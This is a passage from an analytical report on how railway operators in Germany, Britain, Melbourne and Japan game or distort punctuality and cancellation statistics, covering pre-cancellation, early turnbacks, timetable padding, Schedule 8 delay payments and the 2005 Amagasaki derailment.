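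Running the train empty is a clue to the company's motive, though not a decisive one. The imaginary operator cancelled late trains partly to save £500 in running costs, but sending an express to Hamburg without passengers saves little, so cost is an unlikely motive. The company may have needed the train in Hamburg for its next service. An empty train also doesn't have to wait at platforms while people get on and off, so it can catch up and free some station capacity, but it still takes up space on the line between stations. If the only aim was to clear the way for other trains, running it empty achieved just part of that.

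The train drivers' union supports the magazine's account. According to osna.fm's *Train Punctuality*, the union's chairman, Mario Reiß, called the omission of trains from the figures an "open secret" among staff and said his members had repeatedly met such cases at work. His members are well placed to know, but the union also bargains with the management he was accusing.

Reports like these can show that railway staff respond to a measure in a particular way, and how they do it, but not how often. Staff who leak messages choose the damaging ones, not those in which dispatchers decided to run a late train as planned. Two trains in one month could reflect a rare local practice or a routine one. The company's published figures put some limits on how common the practice could be.

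### How far cancellations could move the German rate

Suppose Deutsche Bahn plans 100 trains, all with the same number of stops, and 60 are on time. If it cancels 5 of the 40 late trains, 60 of the remaining 95 are on time, and the punctuality rate rises from 60% to 63.2%. In general, if r is the original rate and c is the share of planned trains that are late and then cancelled, the new rate is r ÷ (1 − c).

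| Late trains cancelled, out of 100 planned | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% |
| 1 | 60.6% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 5 | 63.2% |
| 8 | 65.2% |
| 14 | 69.8% |

Cancelling a few late trains is therefore enough to reach a nearby target but not a distant one. VerkehrsRundschau's *Deutsche Bahn verfehlt ihr Pünktlichkeitsziel* reports a punctuality rate of 58.7% for the first half of 2026. Cancelling a little over 2 late trains in every 100 would have raised it to Palla's 60%. Getting from 60% to the government's 70% would require cancelling more than 14 in every 100.

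In the same half-year, 8% of the company's long-distance trains failed to run for all or part of their route, three percentage points more than a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Bahn* (2026). In the worst case, all 8 in 100 were whole trains, and the company cancelled the extra 3 purely to improve its figure. Then 92 trains ran and 54 were on time. If the 3 had run late instead, the rate would have been 54 out of 95, or 56.8%, so the extra cancellations added less than two points. The true effect must be smaller, because many of these trains missed only some of their stops and because trains also break down.

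The rate has also kept falling. It was 60.1% for 2025, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Bahn* (2026). In September 2026 only 52.4% of long-distance trains were on time, according to UA.News' *Deutsche Bahn considers cutting services to improve punctuality*. ntv's *Fast jeder zweite Fernzug im September zu spät* (2026) predicted that the company would miss its target for the year. If managers were cancelling late trains to protect the figure, they were cancelling too few to stop it falling.

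*BahnMining* (Kriesel, 2019), a talk at a German hackers' congress, reproduced Deutsche Bahn's reasons for leaving cancellations out of its punctuality figures. The company said that it is hard to know what punctuality to assign to a train that is cancelled partway through its journey, that the Swiss and Austrian railways leave cancellations out too, and that more than 99% of its 24,000 daily passenger trains run. The first reason is a difficulty only if the company insists on giving such a train a delay in minutes. It could instead count the missed stops as failures.

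The 99% claim was supposed to cover long-distance as well as local trains, but it fits badly with the company's own data. *Pünktlichkeit und Zugausfälle bei der Deutschen Bahn bis 2018* (Bundesregierung, 2019) reports that 0.2% of long-distance trains did not run at all in 2008 and 1.5% missed part of their route. By 2018 the shares were 1.2% and 4.2%. The definition of punctuality left out cancelled trains throughout, and this made more difference as cancellations increased. Counting them as failures lowers a punctuality rate of 75% by less than 0.2 points when 0.2% of trains are cancelled, and by 0.9 points when 1.2% are. If all 8% of the trains affected in early 2026 had been complete cancellations, the difference would have been 4.7 points.

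Kriesel also computed the punctuality rate himself from timetable data he downloaded throughout 2019, and his monthly results were within about a percentage point of Deutsche Bahn's. This is some evidence that the company accurately reports what it chooses to count.

The company has a second measure that is harder to game. It estimates whether each of its roughly 400,000 daily long-distance passengers reached their destination less than 15 minutes late. About 270,000 have bookings for particular trains, which the company matches with the actual arrivals. It allows for cancelled and replacement trains, and works out how passengers who missed a connection could have continued. It simulates the journeys of the remaining passengers, who travel on season tickets and passes.

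The passenger punctuality rate was 84.3% in 2017 and 80.1% in 2018, higher than the train rate of 78.5% and 74.9%. The opposition members who asked about it had expected it to be lower. The levels of the two rates are not comparable, because the passenger rate allows a delay of 15 minutes and the train rate allows 6, but their changes over time are. If a company cancelled late trains on a large scale, its train rate would tend to rise while its passenger rate fell. Between 2017 and 2018 both fell by about four points.

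### Trains that turn back early or miss stops

An operator can also remove late arrivals from the German punctuality rate by cancelling only some of a train's stops. Kriesel gives the example of a train with four planned stops that is on time at two, late at the third and never reaches the fourth. Passengers would count it as on time at two stops out of four, or 50%, but the company leaves out the missed stop and counts two out of three, or 66%.

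In a practice nicknamed the "Pofalla-Wende", or Pofalla turn, a late train ends its journey before the terminus and turns round so that its return trip can start on time. The nickname refers to Ronald Pofalla, then the board member responsible for the company's infrastructure. When members of parliament asked about the practice in 2019, the government defended it, provided that the delay was about as long as the interval between trains and the passengers put off the train did not overfill the next one.

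The first condition makes sense, because passengers for the last stops can then change to the next train and arrive no later. But if an hourly train is only 30 minutes late, turning it early delays them further. If 80 people are travelling to the last few stops and 60 are waiting there for the return service, all 140 have to wait for the following train. This adds 30 minutes each to the delay they already had, or 4,200 passenger-minutes in total. Passengers who board the return service further along save 30 minutes each because it is now on time. The early turn is worth it if there are 250 of them, who save 7,500 passenger-minutes, but not if there are 100, who save 3,000.

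The punctuality rate improves in both cases, because the late stops disappear and the return trip adds punctual ones. A dispatcher trying to raise the rate would turn the train early whenever possible, while one trying to serve passengers would first have to count them. Outsiders who see only the train's movements can't tell the two dispatchers apart, so turning a train early is not in itself evidence of gaming.

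The second condition is easy to break on a crowded railway. NPR's reporter rode from Munich to Berlin on an express carrying double its capacity, because the company had cancelled another fully booked express at the last minute. Half the passengers had been standing for more than four hours. NPR does not say why the company cancelled the other train.

Melbourne had the same problem with stations in the middle of a route. Metro Trains, the private company that runs the city's suburban railway, had a contract with payments that depended partly on how many trains reached their destination less than five minutes late. When a train fell behind, controllers sometimes ran it past scheduled stops, or sent it straight to the main station instead of round the underground City Loop. The train could then reach its destination on time, but people waiting at the skipped stations had to take another. Passenger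 groups complained that the company was protecting its punctuality figures. Metro Trains replied that altering one train kept the delay from spreading to those behind it, which is essentially Deutsche Bahn's argument. The state later added penalties for skipped stations to the contract.

### Britain's trains that vanished overnight

By 2000, Britain's railways had closed both gaps on paper. Their public performance measure was the share of planned trains that ran their whole route, called at every planned station and reached the terminus within 5 minutes of the timetabled time, or within 10 minutes for long-distance operators. Cancelled trains and trains that skipped a stop therefore counted as failures. On the imaginary line with two late trains out of ten, the measure is 8 out of 10 whether the operator runs the late trains or cancels them.

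Operators could still influence which trains counted as planned. The industry fixed each day's plan at 10 pm the evening before, and the plan did not include trains that operators had removed before then. Railway staff call removing a train this way pre-cancellation, or P-coding, after the code they enter.

Suppose an operator's timetable has 100 trains for Tuesday, but by Monday afternoon the operator has no crew for 20 of them. Its staff remove those 20 before 10 pm, which leaves 80 in the plan. On Tuesday another 5 trains fail to run because of breakdowns and illness. The official cancellation rate is 5 out of 80, or 6.3%, although 25 of the 100 trains in the ordinary timetable did not run. If 70 trains run on time, the public performance measure is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, instead of 70%. Both figures would have included the 20 trains if staff had removed them after 10 pm.

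In 2022 TransPennine Express, which runs trains between cities in the north of England, cancelled far more trains than it was due to report. The Guardian's *Rail firm allowed to understate scale of cancelled services* reports that the company cancelled 30% of its trains in the October half-term holiday and at least 20% in each following week until 20 November. Most of these trains did not run at all, and the rest started or finished at a different station from the advertised one. For the same weeks the company was due to report cancellations of between 5.6% and 11.8%.

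The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, began collecting data on pre-cancellations in January 2023, and its figures confirmed the gap. Its *Pre-cancellation issues continue* (2023) shows TransPennine's cancellation score for the four weeks to 4 March rising from 7.2% to 23.8% once trains pre-cancelled for lack of crew are included. If both scores are simple shares, TransPennine had removed about 18 of every 100 trains in its ordinary timetable by the evening before.

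| Operator and period | Without pre-cancellations | With pre-cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| TransPennine Express, 23 October to 20 November 2022 | 5.6% to 11.8% | 20% to 30% |
| Northern, 16 October to 12 November 2022 | 4.8% | 7% |
| TransPennine Express, 5 February to 4 March 2023 | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| All British operators, 5 February to 4 March 2023 | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Only eight of 24 operators recorded pre-cancellations for lack of crew or trains in that period, and together they raised the national score by 0.4 points. Every operator could use the loophole, but it badly distorted the figures of only one. The statistic was therefore very misleading for passengers in the north of England but fairly accurate for the country as a whole.

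It is less clear that TransPennine was gaming the measure, because it was short of staff. RAIL's *More than 1,000 unreported cancellations by TPE in a month* (2023) reports 1,360 pre-cancellations for lack of crew in four weeks early that year, 312 of them partial. Unlike the operator in the imaginary example, which cancelled trains it could have run, TransPennine mostly had no one to run them, so on the day its only choice was when to record the cancellation. The rule may still have done harm over a longer period, because a company that reports a cancellation rate of 7% when the true rate is 24% faces less pressure to hire and train drivers. The figures don't show whether TransPennine would have recruited faster under a stricter count.

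Operators also had a legitimate reason to cancel early. A passenger who learns at 9 pm that the 7.10 will not run can set an earlier alarm or work from home, instead of finding out at 7.05 and having to wait. A rule that punished early cancellations more than late ones would create another perverse incentive, because operators would have a reason to delay announcing cancellations.

This defence depends on passengers finding out. According to RAIL, a pre-cancelled train is missing from station displays instead of being shown as "cancelled". CrossCountry, another long-distance operator, refused to use the code on ordinary days for this reason. It told The Guardian (*Train cancellation statistics reveal stark divide across country*) that the practice makes a train "disappear" from the systems that sell tickets and leaves the customer confused. An operator can tell passengers early by showing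 the train as cancelled from the evening before, so the benefit to passengers does not justify leaving the train out of the count.

CrossCountry cancelled 14% of its trains in November 2022 and said that none of its pre-cancellations were for lack of crew. If most of the 14% went into the official figures, CrossCountry looked less reliable in them than TransPennine, which cancelled about 20% of its trains that month but reported 11.8% at worst. A ranking like that gives honest operators a reason to start gaming the figures, as Bevan and Hood feared.

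The amount of money involved is less clear. On 1 December 2022, Clive Betts, a Labour MP, asked the government which cancellation figures it used when it penalised operators under their contracts (Betts 2022, *Clive Betts*). Each pre-cancelled train could save an operator part of a penalty if the government used the official figures, but if it used the full count, TransPennine gained only a better public record.

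Later figures suggest that operators did not pre-cancel trains only to conceal cancellations. The Office of Rail and Road's *Passenger rail performance* (2023) records that, in four weeks of early 2023, Northern removed 182 whole trains for lack of crew and TransPennine removed 1,048. By October and November 2023, the regulator counted 2,085 at Northern and 122 at TransPennine. Northern's count had risen more than tenfold even though the regulator was by then publishing these numbers. Crew shortages explain this better than a wish to hide cancellations does, but they are not a complete explanation, because the regulator still published pre-cancellations separately from its main cancellation figure.

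### Slower timetables and thinner ones

An operator can also improve its punctuality score by adding time to the timetable. The British measure checked the time only at the terminus, so extra minutes helped most just before the last stop. Suppose a train is timetabled to take 58 minutes but usually takes 64, so it is 6 minutes late and fails. If the operator changes the timetable to 62 minutes, the same train is 2 minutes late and passes. British timetables often allow a train more time for the final stretch into a busy terminus than for the same stretch on the way out.

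Planners have a good reason to include spare time. In the Science Media Center briefing *Wie wird die Bahn wieder pünktlich* (2025), one expert said that spare time absorbs small delays, while larger ones grow or spread to other trains. He said that German timetables still include spare time, but that the system is now so heavily optimised that it stops working well when trains start out late more often. A longer timetable can also be more accurate. If a journey takes 64 minutes, a passenger who was told 62 can plan better than one who was told 58.

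The placement of slack in a timetable is a clue to its purpose. Spare minutes near a junction where delays arise protect connections and other trains. Spare minutes just before the only stop where punctuality is measured mostly improve the punctuality figure, although they also help the train leave on time for its next trip. Because Deutsche Bahn's rate counts every stop, extra time before the terminus would improve only one arrival per train, and the company gains more by spreading it out. Economists have studied padding more closely in airline schedules, where they have records of millions of flights.

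Running fewer trains is a more drastic remedy, and Deutsche Bahn is considering it. In 2026 it asked a commission to work out how much traffic the network can currently take. Enak Ferlemann, a commission member and former government commissioner for railways, gave the example of the line between Berlin and Hamburg, where one reliable express an hour could replace one every half hour. UA.News reports that in 2025 more than 10% of trains ran on sections loaded above 115%, and that delays from congestion had grown by 150% in ten years. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Internes Papier der Bahn* describes internal papers that also link overloaded hubs to further delays. This evidence supports the company's claim that removing one train can help others, though it concerns regular congestion and not the two trains in September 2025.

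Scheduling fewer trains would raise the punctuality rate, and the removed trains wouldn't count as cancellations because they would never have been planned. Passengers might still be better off. Someone who turns up without a booking waits 15 minutes on average for a half-hourly train and 30 for an hourly one, so switching from half-hourly to hourly trains helps them if it cuts the typical delay by more than 15 minutes. People who book a particular train lose less, provided there is still a seat at a time that suits them. The punctuality rate doesn't measure any of this, so the commission can't work out from it how many trains to remove.

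### The derailment at Amagasaki

On 25 April 2005 a West Japan Railway Company (JR West) commuter train left the track on a curve at Amagasaki, near Osaka, and struck an apartment building. The 23-year-old driver and 106 passengers died. He had overshot the platform at the previous station, reversed, and left more than a minute late. He entered the curve at about 116 km/h, and the speed limit there was 70 km/h.

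JR West measured lateness in seconds and penalised individual drivers for it. A driver who ran late or overshot a platform could be sent to "day-shift education", which meant losing pay, writing reports about his errors and doing menial jobs instead of driving. This driver had been through it once before. After overshooting the platform, he asked the conductor to understate the distance, and the conductor told the control room 8 metres when the train had gone about 72.

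Many accounts of the accident say that the driver was speeding to make up time because he feared the penalty. The official investigators, who reported in 2007, concluded that he probably braked too late because he was distracted by the conductor's radio conversation with the control room and by trying to think of an excuse that would spare him the retraining. The penalty contributed to the crash in both accounts.

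Neither version is specification gaming, because exceeding a speed limit breaks a rule and the conductor's 8 metres was a false report. The German dispatchers and the British planners, whatever their motives, stayed within the rules of their statistics. But the retraining was a perverse incentive, since a penalty meant to make drivers careful gave this one a reason to hide his mistake and think about something other than the track. It was also a very strong incentive on one person, who could not add slack to the timetable or cancel the train. JR West's managers could do both, and they had been cutting the spare time on that line in the years before the crash.

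The penalty was one cause among several. The curve had no equipment to slow a speeding train automatically, and with such equipment the same frightened driver would probably have got round safely. It is also impossible to tell from a single accident how much more often drivers sped or misreported because of JR West's penalties. Measuring that would require speed records and overrun reports from before and after the company introduced the penalties, or from a comparable railway that did not punish drivers for being late.

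## How rail contracts and statistics came to count cancellations

Britain has tried to close the cancellation gap in both its rail contracts and its official statistics. Operators' track access contracts charge for a cancelled train as though it were a very late one. Since 2023, the regulator's official statistics have included an extra figure that counts trains removed the evening before they were due to run.

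### Who pays whom when trains are late

Network Rail, the public body that owns most of Britain's tracks and signals, has a track access contract with each train operator. Schedule 8 of each contract sets out payments for unplanned disruption. When a signal fails and delays an operator's trains, Network Rail pays the operator. When an operator's broken-down train blocks the line, that operator pays Network Rail, and Network Rail pays the other operators whose trains it held up. Operators never pay each other directly, because that would take about 400 separate agreements, according to Network Rail's *Technical overview*.

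Unlike the imaginary government's fine, the payments compensate operators for lost business. Network Rail's *Payments for disruption on the railway* explains that people are less likely to travel by train again after a disrupted journey, and that the payments make up for the fares an operator will lose in the long run. They do not cover refunds to delayed passengers, which the operator pays itself, whoever caused the delay.

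According to ORR's *Schedule 8 performance regime* (2024), the regulator estimates, for each group of services, how much fare revenue the operator loses when average lateness rises by one minute. This gives the rate that Network Rail pays. The regulator also sets benchmarks for average lateness over 28 days. A party that does worse than its benchmark pays, and one that does better receives money.

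Suppose the imaginary line, with its 10 trains a day, has a benchmark of 4 minutes, and each minute of average lateness is worth £500, which is £50 for each minute that one train is late. If two trains are 20 minutes late and the rest are punctual, the average is 4 minutes and nobody pays. If the two trains are only 5 minutes late, the average falls to 1 minute and the operator receives £1,500. If they are 30 minutes late, the average is 6 minutes and the operator pays £1,000. Each minute is worth the same on either side of the benchmark, so there is no longer a sudden jump at 5 minutes.

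ORR bases the benchmarks largely on past performance, so an operator that improves now can expect a harder benchmark at the next review. Soviet managers who held back one year to keep the next year's target easy were responding to a similar incentive.

A passenger operator's payments are also approximate. The scheme uses the operator's own lateness to estimate the delay its trains cause other companies, based on an average relationship between the two. The operator therefore pays as much for a late train that held up no others as for an equally late one that held up ten. Freight operators, by contrast, pay for the delay they actually cause to other operators' trains.

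### Turning a missed stop into minutes

ORR's *PR13 Implementation*, the contract text proposed for the regulator's 2013 review, gives the calculation. Network Rail records lateness at monitoring points, usually four or five stations along a route. It rounds each train's lateness down to a whole minute and stops counting at a cap. If a train fails to reach a monitoring point where it was due to set passengers down, the contract adds a fixed number of minutes, known as "deemed minutes late". Each monitoring point has a weight that reflects how many passengers get off there or at the stations just before it.

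Suppose 40% of passengers get off by a town halfway along the line, 60% stay on to the terminus, and a missed stop counts as 30 minutes of delay. A train that runs 20 minutes late throughout averages 20 minutes per passenger. If a controller turns it round at the town, the average is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 26 minutes. Deutsche Bahn's punctuality rate would leave out the missed stop, but this measure adds 6 minutes for it. Turning the train may still lower the overall average if the return trip then runs on time.

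The sum leaves out the people waiting at the terminus for the return train, because the weights count passengers where they get off. The return train would start from the town and count as punctual, although it never picked them up. A controller can also make up time by skipping a station that is not a monitoring point. The contract adds no minutes for the skipped stop, and the train then looks more punctual at the next monitoring point. Melbourne's passengers complained about this loophole, although Britain's cancellation statistics do count a skipped station.

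### How many minutes a cancelled train should cost

On the imaginary line, suppose the operator pays £50 for each minute that a train is late and a cancelled train counts as 30 minutes. Cancelling then costs £1,500. The full train brings in £900 and costs £500 to run, so running it L minutes late leaves the operator with 400 − 50L. Cancelling pays when

400 − 50L < −1,500

that is, when the train is more than 38 minutes late. With no charge for cancelling, it would pay after 8 minutes, so the charge helps a good deal. But the next train is an hour behind. A train 45 minutes late would still get its passengers home 15 minutes sooner than the next one, and the operator cancels it.

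If a cancellation counts as D minutes, the operator will run the full train unless it is more than D + 8 minutes late, because the train's £400 profit covers 8 minutes of fines at £50 each. To make the operator run every train that would arrive before the next one, D + 8 must equal 60, so D must be 52. The late evening train with 50 passengers loses £350 even when it is punctual, which equals 7 minutes of fines, so cancelling it must count as 67 minutes.

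| Minutes charged for a cancellation | Operator cancels the full train once it is later than | Operator cancels the evening train once it is later than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 minutes | always cancels |
| 30 | 38 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 52 | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 67 | 75 minutes | 60 minutes |

No single figure suits both trains. At 52 minutes, the operator cancels an evening train that is 50 minutes late. At 67, it runs a full train even though the next one has already arrived ahead of it. The British contract sets a separate figure for each group of services, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

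If the contract stopped counting lateness at 30 minutes and also counted a cancellation as 30, the operator would never gain by cancelling the full train, because running it would cost at most £1,500 and still earn the £400. But once the train was 30 minutes late, the contract would give the operator no reason to stop the delay growing to 90.

### One official measure becomes several

The public performance measure counted a cancelled train as a failure, but it gave controllers no reason to look after a train that had already failed. According to the Office of Rail and Road, the industry added a second measure so that controllers and signallers would not "write off" such trains. This was the share of trains that were cancelled or more than 30 minutes late. A controller who terminated a 20-minute-late train early now added a failure that running it to the end would have avoided. Cancelling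 a train that was already 31 minutes late did not worsen either measure.

These were the lead measures until March 2019. ORR now reports punctuality as the share of recorded station stops that trains reach less than one minute late ("On Time") or less than three minutes late ("Time to 3", a key result in its latest release). Both figures leave out stops that a train misses, so cancelling a late train raises them, as in Germany. But ORR also publishes a cancellations score, which gets worse when a train is cancelled. A minister who reads the scores together can see what happened, but setting a target only for punctuality recreates the original fine's incentive to cancel late trains.

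In the cancellations score, a train that runs less than half its route counts as one cancellation. A train that runs further but doesn't complete its route, or that skips any planned station, counts as half. Once a train has skipped one station, it can therefore skip others on the way to its terminus without adding to the score.

### The regulator's letter of January 2023

None of these measures counted trains that operators removed before 10 pm the previous evening, because both the statistics and the contracts started from the timetable at that hour. On 19 January 2023 ORR wrote to every train company about the practice, and *Regulator tells rail industry to ensure cancellation statistics match the passenger experience* (2023) explains its objection. The industry had used the procedure to bring in emergency timetables when storms or damaged track forced wholesale changes, and then measured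 its performance against the replacement timetable. Over the previous year, operators had begun using it to withdraw individual trains for lack of staff or vehicles. ORR called this an inappropriate use of the rules and told them to stop.

It asked Network Rail to coordinate a better method, and in the meantime required operators to report every train they removed for these reasons. It uses those reports to calculate an adjusted cancellations score. In the first four weeks, to 4 February, TransPennine Express removed 1,048 whole trains and parts of 312 others. Each part cancellation counts as half, so the adjustment adds 1,204 cancellations. It also adds the 1,048 whole trains to the number planned. The company's two scores imply that about 6,460 trains remained in its final timetable, of which it cancelled the equivalent of 575.

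Official score: 575 ÷ 6,460 = 8.9%

Adjusted score: (575 + 1,204) ÷ (6,460 + 1,048) = 23.7%

The same release from the Office of Rail and Road gives Grand Central, a small long-distance operator, an adjusted score of 15.8%, compared with an official 5.9%. Grand Central had removed only 56 trains, all because of a shortage of vehicles. The loophole could therefore badly distort a small company's figures even with few cancellations.

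The gap was slightly wider in the next four weeks, to 4 March, when TransPennine's official score was 7.2% and its adjusted score 23.8%. The Railway Magazine's *TransPennine Express cancelled equivalent of nearly one in four trains* reports that TransPennine removed 1,093 whole trains for lack of crew, and Northern 380. TransPennine blamed sickness, a large training programme and the lack of an overtime agreement with its drivers. ORR warned that it might impose a new way of recording these trains if the industry had no satisfactory plan by the end of April.

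Publishing the figures gave passengers more information but did not end the practice. By November 2023 TransPennine's count had dropped sharply, but Northern's had risen to 2,085 even though its figures were published too, so publication is unlikely to explain TransPennine's drop. Nine operators reported pre-cancellations caused by their own shortages, up from seven in the first release.

The data also improved in one respect in April 2023, when the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) began collecting figures on trains removed because Network Rail itself was short of staff. ORR's autumn figures show that Transport for Wales removed 115 whole trains because of its own shortages and 139 because of Network Rail's. A count limited to operators' shortages would have missed more than half of these removals.

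The adjusted score also leaves out trains removed because of severe weather or long-running track problems, and operators count removed trains by hand without a verified method. An operator could improve its score by under-reporting them, but that would be false recording rather than gaming.

### What counts as a cancellation

ORR had expected to settle the matter by clarifying the existing definition. In *Late notice pre-cancellations*, a letter to the passenger watchdog Transport Focus, Helfet (2024) explained why this had failed. The industry's measurement group had found that operators treated the same shortage in different ways. Many cancelled trains early but recorded them so that they still counted as cancellations. Others removed them from the final timetable, so they did not count. Some changed their plans even earlier, based on a forecast of available crew, and some cancelled nothing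 until the day.

Two operators with equally bad staffing could therefore report very different cancellation rates, and passengers or ministers comparing those rates would learn more about how each operator recorded cancellations than about how well its trains ran.

The group also disagreed about the definition of a cancellation. ORR held that any train advertised to the public as cancelled was a cancellation, whatever the cause and whenever the operator decided it. Network Rail and some others argued that a train cancelled before 10 pm was no longer part of the planned service, so it could not count. Network Rail stood to benefit from this reading, because the statistics normally left out the late pre-cancellations that it caused. But the reading also matched the 10 pm rule that the industry had long used, so there was a real dispute about the specification.

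ORR's reading closes the gap by counting what passengers were told. But an operator would still benefit from removing a train from the displays without marking it as cancelled, the practice CrossCountry had objected to. The definition therefore works only if ORR also enforces the duty to tell passengers, and by 2024 the industry's code on passenger information included new requirements to tell them.

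Moving the deadline has a similar limit. ORR had earlier used a threshold of 72 hours before departure, reasoning that many passengers plan and operators draw up staff rosters about that far ahead. Suppose an operator knows on Monday that it will have no crew for 20 trains on Friday evening. It can keep them out of the cancellation figures by removing them from the timetable on Thursday under a 10 pm rule, or by Tuesday evening under a 72-hour rule. The longer deadline gives passengers more warning and counts cancellations caused by late sickness, but operators can still avoid counting cancellations from a shortage they foresee weeks ahead. A rule with no deadline would count every timetable change as a cancellation, including a reduced service before a storm, which would give operators a reason to keep promising trains they could not run. Helfet therefore asked for views on exceptions for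 emergency timetables.

The industry missed its target of settling the definition by 23 June 2024, and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) kept collecting the figures by hand. In 2026 the two counts were still published separately. ORR's *P-coded cancellations* describes a release every four weeks, and the headline cancellations score was still measured against the 10 pm timetable. ORR reported that this score was 4.1% for April to June 2026 and that 85.0% of recorded stops were within three minutes of the scheduled time.

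The adjusted figure has nonetheless gained official standing. In *Railways*, a minister's written reply to a parliamentary question about cancellations by government-run operators, Mather (2025) directed the questioner to the table of adjusted scores. The reply does not settle whether the government uses the fuller count when it penalises operators, which Clive Betts had asked three years earlier.

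### Counting passengers instead of trains

All of these repairs are still based on trains, whereas ORR's statistic for average passenger lateness estimates how late passengers are. It multiplies each train's delay at a monitoring point by the number of people expected to get off there. If the train misses the stop, ORR assumes those passengers are late by one and a half times the interval between trains, which is 45 minutes on a half-hourly service and 90 on an hourly one. This rule applies to the statistic, not to the minutes counted in the contracts.

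The table applies these measures to the imaginary line, where two of the 10 trains are 20 minutes late and the operator either runs or cancels them. The last row is the passengers' actual delay if they all catch the next train.

| Measure | Run both late trains | Cancel both |
|---|---|---|
| On time, among trains that ran | 80% | 100% |
| Public performance measure | 80% | 80% |
| Cancelled or over 30 minutes late | 0% | 20% |
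| Average lateness, cancellation counted as 30 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Passengers less than 15 minutes late | 80% | 80% |
| ORR's average passenger lateness | 4 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Actual average delay | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

ORR's passenger statistic penalises a cancellation more than the delay alone would justify, so it favours running trains. But every British measure in the table would show a perfect day if the operator removed two trains before 10 pm and ran the other eight on time. Weighting by passengers does not help if the calculation uses a timetable from which the operator has already removed trains.

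ORR's statistic also treats each leg of a journey separately. Suppose a passenger reaches a junction 6 minutes late, misses an hourly connection and gets home an hour late. The statistic records a 6-minute delay on the first train and none on the second. Deutsche Bahn's passenger punctuality rate covers the whole journey and would count this passenger as late. That rate was 67.4% in 2024, while 62.5% of the company's long-distance trains were punctual.

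The two rates allow different delays, so only their changes are comparable. Between 2017 and 2024 the passenger rate fell by 16.9 percentage points and the train rate by 16.0. If the company calculated both in the same way throughout, passengers' journeys worsened only slightly faster than the train rate suggested, so cancellations are unlikely to have inflated the train rate much. However, because of its 15-minute limit, the German passenger rate counts a 20-minute delay the same as a cancellation, as the table shows, while ORR's measure counts the extra minutes. A measure that followed whole journeys and also counted minutes would avoid both faults, but it would require much more data on where each passenger was going.

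### What staff respond to, and the effort spent on blame

A better measure changes little if the people who run the trains ignore it. *Review of Rail Performance Incentives* (Le Masurier, Robertson and Salter, 2020), a study by the consultancy SYSTRA for ORR, drew on 38 interviews with more than 50 people in the industry and 32 survey responses. Control-room staff at passenger operators said that Schedule 8 did not guide their decisions and that few of them understood it. They talked instead about how many passengers a decision would affect, punctuality targets and pride in the job.

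Some senior managers and outside bodies, however, suspected that signallers favoured long-distance trains because delays to them cost Network Rail more. They also thought that in bad weather Network Rail and the operators each waited for the other to cut the timetable, because an operator gets compensation if Network Rail imposes the cut but not if the operator asks for it. The reduced timetable may then come too late to be useful.

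SYSTRA interviewed no signallers, and 23 of the 32 survey responses came from passenger operators or their owners. People also tend to describe their own motives more kindly than their rivals' motives. Le Masurier and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone manipulated Schedule 8 for money at passengers' expense. The study is better evidence of what controllers know about the payments than of what the payments lead companies to do.

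Interviewees' less flattering remarks about their own companies deserve more weight. One manager at a passenger operator said that when the company was close to breaching its franchise limit on cancellations, it might ask controllers to run a late train through to its destination so that the train would not count as cancelled. The manager conceded that this was "not ideal for customers". The limit gave the operator a reason to keep running a train it would otherwise have turned back or withdrawn, the opposite of the imaginary operator's choice.

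An executive at a company that owns several operators said that staff bonuses at Network Rail depended partly on keeping down the number of temporary speed restrictions. According to the executive, Network Rail removed many of them as the end of the financial year approached, then began putting them back in the same places from 10 April. SYSTRA did not check this accusation, which came from a business partner of Network Rail, but a yearly count does encourage this sort of gaming.

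The most widely shared complaint was about blame. ORR's *Review of Rail Performance Incentives* (2020), a desk study that SYSTRA wrote alongside the interviews, records a belief in the industry that the payments may reward companies for shifting responsibility for delays instead of reducing them. In one operator's example, replacing a faulty part on 55 trains at £200 each costs £11,000. If that prevents 10 minutes of delay a week, it saves 520 minutes a year, worth £26,000 at the imaginary line's £50 a minute. A clerk who persuaded Network Rail to accept responsibility for the same 520 minutes would save the operator just as much without making any train arrive sooner.

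Freight operators employ teams to do such work. One operator told SYSTRA that it set its staff a target for the percentage of delay minutes to dispute. Some disputes are useful, because correcting a wrong record helps the company find out which part caused the delay, and the £11,000 repair makes sense only if it knows that. But a target for the percentage of minutes disputed rewards weak disputes as well. Network Rail staff also complained that an operator gained nothing from Schedule 8 by helping to limit a delay that was Network Rail's responsibility, so it could not make a business case for helping.

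### Payments under Great British Railways

The government plans to address the dispute over blame by merging the companies involved. The Railways Bill, which entered Parliament in November 2025, would create Great British Railways (GBR), a single body responsible for the tracks and for publicly funded passenger services. Payments between the track owner and those services would then stay within one organisation. ORR has added a mechanism to the relevant contracts that can switch off Schedule 8 payments for GBR's operators, provided that sufficiently robust incentives to improve performance are in place. The industry would still record who caused each delay.

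Stopping the payments would remove the financial reason to argue over 520 minutes. It would also remove the charge for a cancelled stop, so GBR's managers would face only the targets set by the government and ORR. If those targets used the headline score, the 10 pm rule would matter more.

Until then the existing scheme stays in force. In *CP7 passenger train performance reset* (2024), ORR planned new financial settings for Schedule 8 from 1 April 2026. ORR still sees a need for a mechanism like Schedule 8 to protect the revenue of operators outside GBR, including freight companies and passenger companies that run without a government contract. Network Rail's *Developing GBR’s charges and performance schemes* describes early talks with the industry in 2026 and a formal consultation in 2027. The new scheme is due to cover 2029 to 2034, but the number of minutes a cancelled train will count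 as has yet to be decided.

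## Evidence from airline delay rules and hospital waiting targets

British rail operators ran short of crew in the same years that the regulator changed its statistics, so rail records can't isolate the effect of any one rule. The evidence from American airlines and English hospitals is better because the airlines report the times of millions of flights a year and the hospitals record when each emergency patient arrives and leaves.

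The effect of a rule is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second, so researchers have to estimate it. Suppose an airline cancels 100 flights in the summer before a rule and 130 in the summer after, but the second summer is stormier. Researchers can use past storms to estimate how many cancellations such weather usually causes, or compare the airline with one that flew through the same storms but was exempt from the rule. If the exempt airline went from 100 cancellations to 120, the rule accounts for 10 of the first airline's extra 30. This estimate relies on the assumption that nothing else changed differently for the two airlines.

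### The three-hour rule for waiting aircraft

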